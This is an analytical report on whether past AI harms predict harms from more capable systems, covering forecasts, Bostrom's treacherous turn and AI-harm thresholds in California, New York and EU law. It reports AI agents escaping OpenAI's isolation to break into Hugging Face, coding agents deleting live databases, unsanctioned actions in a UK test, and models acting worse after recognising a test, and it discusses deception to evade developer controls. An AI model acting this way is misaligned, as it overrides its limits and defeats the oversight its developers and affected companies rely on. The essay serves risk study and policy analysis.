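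Counting record years is a poor way to detect growth in the size of harms. Suppose every harm grew in proportion to the number of years, counting 2010 as year one, so that an event in 2026 did 17 times as much damage as the same event in 2010. With a = 0.7, Krug's results for distributions that widen over time imply that the expected number of record years would rise only from 3.4 to about 4.5, which is well within chance variation. Tests of what newer systems can do could reveal a change of that size long before the record of harm did.

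## Does the record show what more capable AI could do?

The record since 2010 gives little direct evidence of how much harm more capable AI could do. The largest death toll with an established link came from MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, while the most capable agents have so far caused only small known losses. Past cases partly support both the argument that more capable systems make much worse harm possible and the argument, based on how earlier technologies spread, that society will cope. They cannot settle the question, because some of the feared harms would leave no evidence before they happened.

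### From capability to harm

The harm curve is the relation between the capability of AI systems and the largest harm they can cause. The argument that it rises has four premises:

- More capable systems can do more kinds of damage.
- People give them more access to money, machines and data, because they are more useful.
- Companies and users run many copies of the same system.
- Defences improve more slowly than the systems do.

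The conclusion is about possible harm. Actual harm also requires a fault, a criminal or a bad decision, so the largest harm on record is only a lower limit on what the systems of the time could have done. The harm AI could do could therefore have grown even while the largest recorded harm stayed the same.

There is good evidence that more capable systems can do more kinds of damage. A trading program can lose money and a driving system can crash a car, but general-purpose models appear in cases of suicide, fraud, sexual abuse, hacking and a missile strike, although many of those links are only alleged. Agents have also caused accidents in which the system selects the harmful action. But a wider range of harms does not necessarily include a larger one, since MCAS contributed to 346 deaths even though it could do only one thing.

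The evidence on access is mixed. Coding agents have had enough access to delete live databases, and the Pentagon used a planning system that included Claude in a war. But Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that high-stakes fields adopt new methods very slowly. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

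They say they are cautious partly because complex models are hard to test. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness.

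Simple systems can have extensive access too. MCAS could move an airliner's stabiliser, and Robodebt's averaging rule could create debts for hundreds of thousands of people. A system's power depends on how much control an institution gives it, and capability is only one reason for giving it control.

It is easy to establish that capable AI can be copied, but this is also true of other software. Waymo's cars share software, as did the 8.5 million computers that a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed in 2024. For capable models, copying mainly makes a dangerous ability harder to contain. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the abilities of the best models become publicly available within a few months.

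The same essay gives reasons to doubt that defences must fall behind. For years, automatic tools that anyone could download have found software flaws faster than people can. Defenders have gained at least as much from these tools as attackers have, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet went through a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. The rise in attacks that security companies reported for October 2026 may be the start of another such period, though nobody has measured how much of it AI caused.

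### CSET's finding of a weak correlation

The main empirical challenge to the argument comes from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, which reported in October 2025 that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". The evidence is in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which sorts the ways AI leads to harm into six mechanisms and checks them against a random sample from the AI Incident Database. Errors, malfunctions and bias played a part in 89 of the 200 incidents sampled.

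Many of her examples involve systems built for a single task. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat an English exam for someone else. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Staff still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set disabled people's home care hours got them wrong for more than 19% of recipients, and nobody found the errors until a lawsuit forced an inspection.

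A system can also do harm while working as intended. Chicago's police introduced microphones that detect gunfire, and the alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day. An evaluation found that officers then took longer to reach emergency callers and made fewer arrests.

These cases show that a simple system can do serious harm when an institution uses it carelessly. They are not enough to establish a correlation between capability and harm, and Hoffmann did not calculate one. That would require knowing how capable each system was and how much it was used, including systems that harmed nobody. Outsiders often can't tell which model was involved. For 48 of the 200 sampled incidents, Hoffmann could not determine whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one for a harmful purpose.

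Her finding is also about a system's tendency to cause harm, while the harm curve is about the largest harm it could cause. The tendency can fall while the largest possible harm rises, as when safer driving software leads to a larger fleet of cars that all share one fault.

A common reply to CSET is that widely capable agents are too recent to appear in the data. Their short record could hide a much higher risk. Suppose 1,000 simple systems have each run for ten years, and ten capable agents have each run for one. If an agent were 100 times as likely to cause a severe harm in a given year, agents would still account for only about 9% of the severe harms. CSET published its finding before the attack on Hugging Face and nearly all the other known breaches by agents, so the finding provides little evidence about such breaches.

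The reply that agents are too recent gets weaker with time. It would no longer be reasonable if agents had worked in companies and public services for several years and still caused no more severe harm per task than simpler software. Evidence that stronger models caused more severe harm than weaker ones in the same job with the same access would count against CSET's finding. Nobody has published that comparison for models in real use.

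### Test scores and the running maximum since 2023

Capability has grown faster than the worst established harm. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, with four options per question. When researchers published it in November 2023, GPT-4 answered about 39% correctly, while guessing would give 25%. Two years later, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model scored about 92%.

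Over those two years, the highest death toll from a single event with an established link to a learned system stayed at two, while the highest alleged toll for general-purpose models rose from one to two. Anyone who compared the series in November 2025 would have concluded that the size of the worst harm hardly depended on how capable the AI was.

By March 2026 the same comparison would have looked very different, because the alleged toll had risen to eight with the shooting in Tumbler Ridge and then to at least 156 with the strike on the school in Minab. Neither jump clearly resulted from better models. The best-documented error at Minab was an old entry in a targeting database, and a model that scored lower on science questions would not have corrected it. A few such jumps are not enough data to estimate a curve. Use of AI also grew quickly after 2023, so a correlation between harm and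 capability could reflect wider use.

Tests of dangerous behaviour can provide evidence before any harm occurs. Agents took unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's challenge in July 2026. These actions caused no known harm, so they do not affect the running maximum, but they show that current models with internet access can take such steps without instructions.

Repeating the same challenge with each new model would be more informative than a single result. Higher success rates for newer models under identical conditions would be direct evidence that more capable AI can do more harm, even in a year when nobody was hurt. A flat success rate over several generations would count against that argument, at least for attacks of this kind.

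### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they don't mean that its effects will be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They expect the effects to take decades because, even when researchers invent a method quickly, companies have to build products with it, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production around it.

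On this view most harm comes from use, so slow adoption also slows the harm. Failures appear while few people depend on the system, and companies, courts and regulators respond before it spreads further. Narayanan and Kapoor give the flash crash as an example, because regulators introduced circuit breakers after it. They also cite driverless cars, where Waymo was cautious and had the best safety results, while Uber and Cruise took more risks and left the business. They think safety was part of the reason for Waymo's success, which is plausible, but a handful of companies is a small sample.

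They also say the process worked badly for social media. Companies faced little pressure to make their feeds safer, because proving that a feed caused a harm is much harder than proving that a car did. Institutions were also slow to stop Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, and responded mostly by compensating people afterward.

This view has two limits as a guide to the worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although Minab has the highest alleged death toll of any case involving a general-purpose model. Slow adoption also doesn't restrain criminals, who don't need an organisation's approval to use a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in their second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and base their optimism about misuse on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. But they call the US government's work on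 resilience underwhelming. Their forecast of manageable harm therefore depends partly on policies that governments have yet to adopt.

The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts what it says about jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because models can develop abilities their developers did not expect. If he is right, a dangerous ability could be in wide use before anyone has prepared for it.

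Narayanan and Kapoor suggest watching how quickly AI spreads into consequential work. Their view would be seriously weakened if agents took over important tasks in hospitals, banks or power grids within a year or two and then caused a disaster too quickly for anyone to intervene. The database deletions of 2026 are a small piece of evidence against their view. Their 2025 essay predicted that systems would have to prove themselves in less critical work first, but some companies gave agents access to live data with few safeguards.

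### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a good safety record could mislead people. He imagined AI systems gradually coming to drive cars and trains and control military drones. Early systems make mistakes that kill some people. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Eventually a very capable system passes every test, its developers release it, and it acts against them.

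Nick Bostrom described how an AI system could cooperate with its developers until it is strong enough to act against them successfully. He called this the treacherous turn. It requires a system whose goals differ from its developers' and which understands that they would change it or shut it down if they found out. While the system is weak, cooperating is the best way to protect its goals. Its behaviour improves as it becomes more capable, because it also gets better at working out what its developers want to see.

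By the rule of three, 300 successes in a row are good evidence that an ordinary system fails in less than 1% of trials. But they can't distinguish a safe system from one that deliberately behaves well under observation. Both would pass all 300 trials, so the results don't change the relative odds of the two.

This problem arises for systems that can reason about their situation and recognise a test. Waymo's falling crash rate is still good evidence about its driving, because there is no sign that the software has aims of its own or could plan to behave well only until a certain date.

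Some current models can recognise a test, as Bostrom's system would need to, but the incidents are not evidence of the plan he describes. When Anthropic recreated one of its 2026 incidents, newer models correctly identified the environment as a simulation before taking harmful actions. These models behaved worse after recognising the test, whereas Bostrom's system would behave better. The agents in the known incidents also made little effort to wait for a better opportunity, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond solving the exercise.

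Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes a disaster against its developer's wishes, as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could determine whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly might steal them, and its owner would switch it off.

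That argument works well for a system that can't hide its faults, but they recognise that it is much weaker for one that can. They call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and protect the outside systems that a deceptive model would have to attack. They disagree with Bostrom mainly about whether these methods will keep working as models improve.

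More years of good behaviour by AI systems can't settle the disagreement between Bostrom and the engineering view, because both expect them. Clumsy attempts at deception by weaker models would be evidence against Bostrom's prediction that AI will turn on people without warning, because developers could catch and study those attempts. So would tests in which inspectors reliably identified models that colleagues had secretly trained to deceive, if the inspectors could still do so as models became more capable. Repeated failures to identify them would be evidence against the engineering view.

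### Extinction and the anthropic shadow

No human record can include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people who rely on the past will therefore underestimate such risks. The paper was mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

Their simplest model has two quantities. P is the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q is the probability that humanity would survive it. Given that people are here to ask the question, the probability that the catastrophe happened is:

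PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has probability P of happening and humanity has probability Q of surviving it, survivors who estimate P from their own history will get, on average, PQ/(1 − P + PQ). When P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times what the survivors would infer. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. "Anthropic Shadow" (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that history gives no reliable estimate of the probability of an event that nobody could survive.

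Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion, because human survival is itself evidence that such catastrophes are rare. For example, a species with a 10% chance of surviving each eruption might have lived through 11 periods and found traces of exactly one eruption. The table compares two possible values for the chance of an eruption in each period.

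| Evidence | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| The species survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| It finds exactly one eruption, given that it survived | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Among species that survive, finding just one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1/2 than if it is 1/11. This effect produces the figure of 5.5. But surviving at all is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Together, the evidence favours 1/11, exactly the frequency the species observed, by about 72 to 1.

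Thomas also imagines someone on Mars who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Unlike people on Earth, that person could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. But if they all know the same facts about Earth's history, Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ. His argument assumes that ordinary reasoning about chance still applies when the outcome affects how many observers exist, and he expects some philosophers to dispute this.

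The two sides could in principle test for the effect using the Moon's craters, a record that doesn't depend on anyone's survival and is much better preserved than Earth's. If accurate dating showed the same recent rate of large impacts on the Moon as on Earth, that would count against a strong shadow. A much higher rate on the Moon would suggest that Earth's record understates the risk. Ćirković and colleagues note that the dating is not yet good enough, and that most of the Moon's large craters come from an unusual period about 4 billion years ago.

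The dispute over the anthropic shadow matters less for AI, because a short history of weaker systems is a poor guide to later ones whichever side is right. If the risk of extinction from AI had been 10% a year since 2010, humanity would have had about a 17% chance of surviving all 17 years. At 1% a year, the chance would have been about 84%. On Thomas's view, survival is therefore moderate evidence against the higher figure and almost none against the lower one. On the opposing view, it is evidence against neither. Both calculations assume a constant risk, but the systems that people fear did not exist for most of those years.

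### Would smaller disasters come first?

If smaller disasters usually come before larger ones, society would have a chance to act before the worst happened. One reason to expect this order is that smaller disasters are more common. If deaths from AI disasters followed the kind of heavy-tailed distribution found for data breaches and wars, the first disaster to kill more than 1,000 people would have about an 80% chance of killing fewer than 10,000.

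Some past failures also had precedents. Knight Capital had a much smaller software loss before its large one, and the Lion Air crash revealed the fault in MCAS before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. If models improve gradually, a system that can barely carry out a dangerous attack should appear before one that does so easily, and its failed attempts should attract attention. The agents' attack on Hugging Face could be such a warning, since it exposed weak isolation and poor monitoring but did little damage.

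The warnings might not come. The 80% figure depends on large and small events having the same kind of cause, and a new ability could cause large events without causing small ones. Someone who gained the means to make a dangerous virus might try to do as much damage as possible on the first attempt. A system planning a treacherous turn would avoid giving warnings. A serious fault in a widely used model might affect thousands of organisations the first time it appeared.

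To prevent harm, a warning also has to reach someone who acts on it. Knight repaired only the system that had failed, regulators kept the 737 MAX flying after the first crash, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert about misbehaving agents.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found public responses tagged for only 48 of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, or 5%. The tag covers official statements that acknowledge an incident, so it misses repairs that a company made quietly, and it does not show whether the response worked. The paper also found that incidents often drew few or no formal responses when a large technology company had both built and operated the system. The strongest demands for new laws followed incidents, typically deepfakes, whose makers were mostly unknown. Public pressure may therefore depend more on who was hurt, and how,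 than on what an incident reveals about future danger.

Warnings seem most likely for ordinary faults and for crime, where many people make many attempts and most attempts fail visibly. They seem least likely for deliberate mass killing with a new technology and for systems that hide their aims. One very large disaster with no smaller precedent of the same kind would be strong evidence against relying on warnings. A series of moderate disasters with a common cause, far enough apart for people to act between them, would be evidence for relying on them, but the warnings would do little good if each response was as narrow as Knight's.

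## What size of harm do forecasters and lawmakers expect next?

In mid-2026 the median expert on a forecasting panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. In October 2025 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. California's law on advanced AI sets a similar threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The law also specifies how the model must have been involved, and none of the deadliest past cases meets those conditions.

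### Forecasts by size of harm

The 62% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate) between 19 May and 10 June. "Expert" is a broad term here. The 277 experts in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier survey in the same series, included 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers.

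Anyone who registers can forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. In January 2025, its 135 forecasters gave a median probability of 75% but a mean of 64%, so a minority must have given much lower figures. People bet mostly with play money on Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. The forecasting group Samotsvety published estimates for many kinds of catastrophe in October 2024. The table also includes the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues.

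| Harm | Deadline | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 |
| AI malfunction with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 80% | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| AI incident costing $1 billion, at $10 million per death | End of 2030 | 71% | Manifold, October 2025 |
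| AI malfunction with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 40% | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| Over 1 million deaths from AI in one year | Ten years from 2024 | About 10% | Samotsvety, October 2024 |
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from one kind of risk | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 |
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 |

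The Metaculus and Manifold figures predate the Minab strike and the attack on Hugging Face. Metaculus's forecast for the larger malfunction had already risen from 25% in December 2024, when only 36 forecasters had answered that question.

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. For a scenario in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts put both figures at about 12% and none of the 24 risks below 5%.

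Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up the 24 probabilities, because one catastrophe could belong to several categories. Eighteen independent risks, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would together give an 85% chance of at least one. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

### Why the answers differ

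The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 50-death event would happen if it did happen. Experts and superforecasters gave a one in four chance that, in that case, it would come by 2031. Multiplying this by the experts' 62% chance of the event gives roughly 16% by 2031. Metaculus forecasters give 80% for a similar period, even though their question requires twice as many deaths.

Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in dollar thresholds. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 cost large US companies $5.4 billion. An AI malfunction that did the same damage would pass the Metaculus threshold of $1 billion but fall far short of $100 billion.

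The rules on cause should push the Metaculus figure down. According to one summary, the AI system has to behave unexpectedly, and harm doesn't count if a person ordered it or if it came from negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. A strict reading would exclude almost every large case since 2010, because someone nearly always missed a warning. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel named cyberattacks and military systems among the most likely causes, so its question seems to include deliberate use.

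The outcome of a Manifold question can depend heavily on its rules about fault. One question covers deaths or damage within three days and requires AI to be the primary cause, which it explains in terms of legal or moral fault. Another is about AI being blamed for 1,000 deaths by 2035. Under its rules, deaths in a fleet of self-driving cars can add up over many years, so widespread use of the cars could produce a "yes" even if they are safer than human drivers.

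Respondents to the survey by Saeri and colleagues could also count cumulative totals. MIT FutureTech gives the question as "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur". After a pilot test, the researchers raised the catastrophic level for financial harm from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

Losses could add up to even the higher threshold over several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect Americans to report $25 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow. At that pace, total losses from 2026 onwards would pass $100 billion in 2029 without any single large event. Most of that crime might happen even without AI. The gap between the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress gives a better idea of what AI could add.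 For 2031, they expect losses of $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, a difference of $24 billion.

The choice of panel matters most for extreme harms. Hadshar describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters thought the 50-death event slightly more likely than the experts did. The two groups may therefore both expect serious accidents but disagree about whether one could become a global catastrophe.

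Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and some risks had as few as 34 raters.

### How far the forecasts rest on the record

Past cases alone would support a lower probability than the 80% on Metaculus. If any automated system counts and the two 737 MAX crashes are treated as one event, the past 17 years contain one event with at least 100 deaths and an established link to the system. At that rate, the chance of another within six years is about 30%. The record contains no such event for learned systems or general-purpose models. The forecasters must therefore expect AI to become more dangerous or more widely used, or expect a $1 billion loss to come first.

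The two Metaculus forecasts also imply how quickly events become rarer as their harm increases. If such events occur independently, an 80% chance means an average of about 1.6 events over the period, and a 40% chance means about 0.5. Raising the threshold from 100 deaths to 1,000 therefore makes events about three times rarer, which gives a tail exponent of 0.5, close to the figure for wars between states. If the events qualified through financial losses instead, the exponent would be about 0.2, a heavier tail than in any of the older fields. This is only a rough check, because 141 people answered one question and 41 answered the other.

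Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected the 50-death event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They ranked transport accidents lower, although the deadliest single event with an established link is an airliner crash.

Samotsvety's forecasters used the historical record where one existed. For natural pandemics, they started from the four pandemics in the past century that killed over a million people in a year. AI has no such record, and their six estimates for it ranged from 1% to 40%. They combined these using the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 9.7%. A simple average would have given about 17%.

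One of the six showed how he or she reached 40%. The forecaster saw a 40% chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within ten years, and a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year if it arrived. Without superintelligence, the chance of so many deaths was 20%:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

Superintelligence accounts for 70% of the total. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible but accepted the rest of the estimate would put the total at 20%. The estimate includes wars fought with AI, so it overlaps with Samotsvety's separate 23% estimate for war.

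In two other surveys, experts also gave higher estimates of harm when they assumed more capable AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert's estimated probability of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 rose fivefold if AI progressed rapidly. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if language models could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. In both surveys the experts were judging hypothetical AI, and they could not determine from past harms how much to raise their estimates.

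Saeri and colleagues say that the record of past harms can partly guide estimates for some risks, such as cybercrime. Their experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentrated power, which have no past rates to base estimates on.

### The thresholds in law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier" models, which developers train using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

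- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Developers must also report some smaller events, such as a loss of control that injures one person. Gomez and colleagues note that developers must report an event that caused no actual harm in only one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

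New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed it with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 largely replaced that text with California's wording, which would set the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at more than 50.

The European Union's AI Act sets a far lower threshold. A single death can count as a "serious incident", and so can serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers can't easily apply the fundamental rights criterion, because they would first have to work out which laws are relevant and what a breach would look like in their own data.

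The 22 deaths linked to chatbots would not reach California's threshold even if added together, and the law does not allow adding up separate incidents. But in the EU, any one of these deaths could count as a serious incident if investigators established the link to the chatbot.

Gomez and colleagues prefer the graded thresholds in the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms. Under those rules, an incident can be significant because it affects 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, reaches two member states or costs over €100,000. Firms must also count incidents with the same root cause as one. A similar rule for AI could treat the many sexualised images generated by Grok as one large incident.

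### Three past events against the thresholds

This table applies the tests to three events as if the laws and the Metaculus question had covered them at the time. The California column also describes New York's amended law.

| Event | Metaculus, 100 deaths or $1 billion | California | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air crash, 2018 | Probably not | No | No |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Not on current evidence | No | No |
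| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | No | Not a catastrophe, but possibly reportable | Unclear |

The Lion Air crash killed 189 people, enough to meet all three thresholds. But MCAS was not a frontier model, and the EU's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The crash would probably not count on Metaculus either, for the same reason and because poor design and oversight contributed to it.

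At least 156 people died at Minab, and the planning system included Claude. Nobody has shown that Claude did any of the three things on California's list, and the EU's AI Act excludes military uses. The Metaculus question requires a malfunction, but the best-documented error was an old database entry that people had failed to correct. Even if the Pentagon's report confirms that reliance on AI contributed, forecasters could disagree about whether software that passes on outdated information has malfunctioned.

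The Forecasting Research Institute's question comes closer to covering the Minab strike, because its panel saw military systems as a likely cause. But the strike happened about three months before the survey, so the median forecast should have been near 100% if most of the panel thought the strike counted and the question included earlier events.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved much more like the systems these rules were written for. They got around OpenAI's isolation and broke into another company without instructions, but the known damage was far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt. California's rule on deception might still apply, because it exempts tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI was instead testing whether the agents could exploit software flaws. Regulators would have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely evaded its controls, and whether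 the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's rules might also apply, depending on whether copying one user's private data breached a fundamental right.
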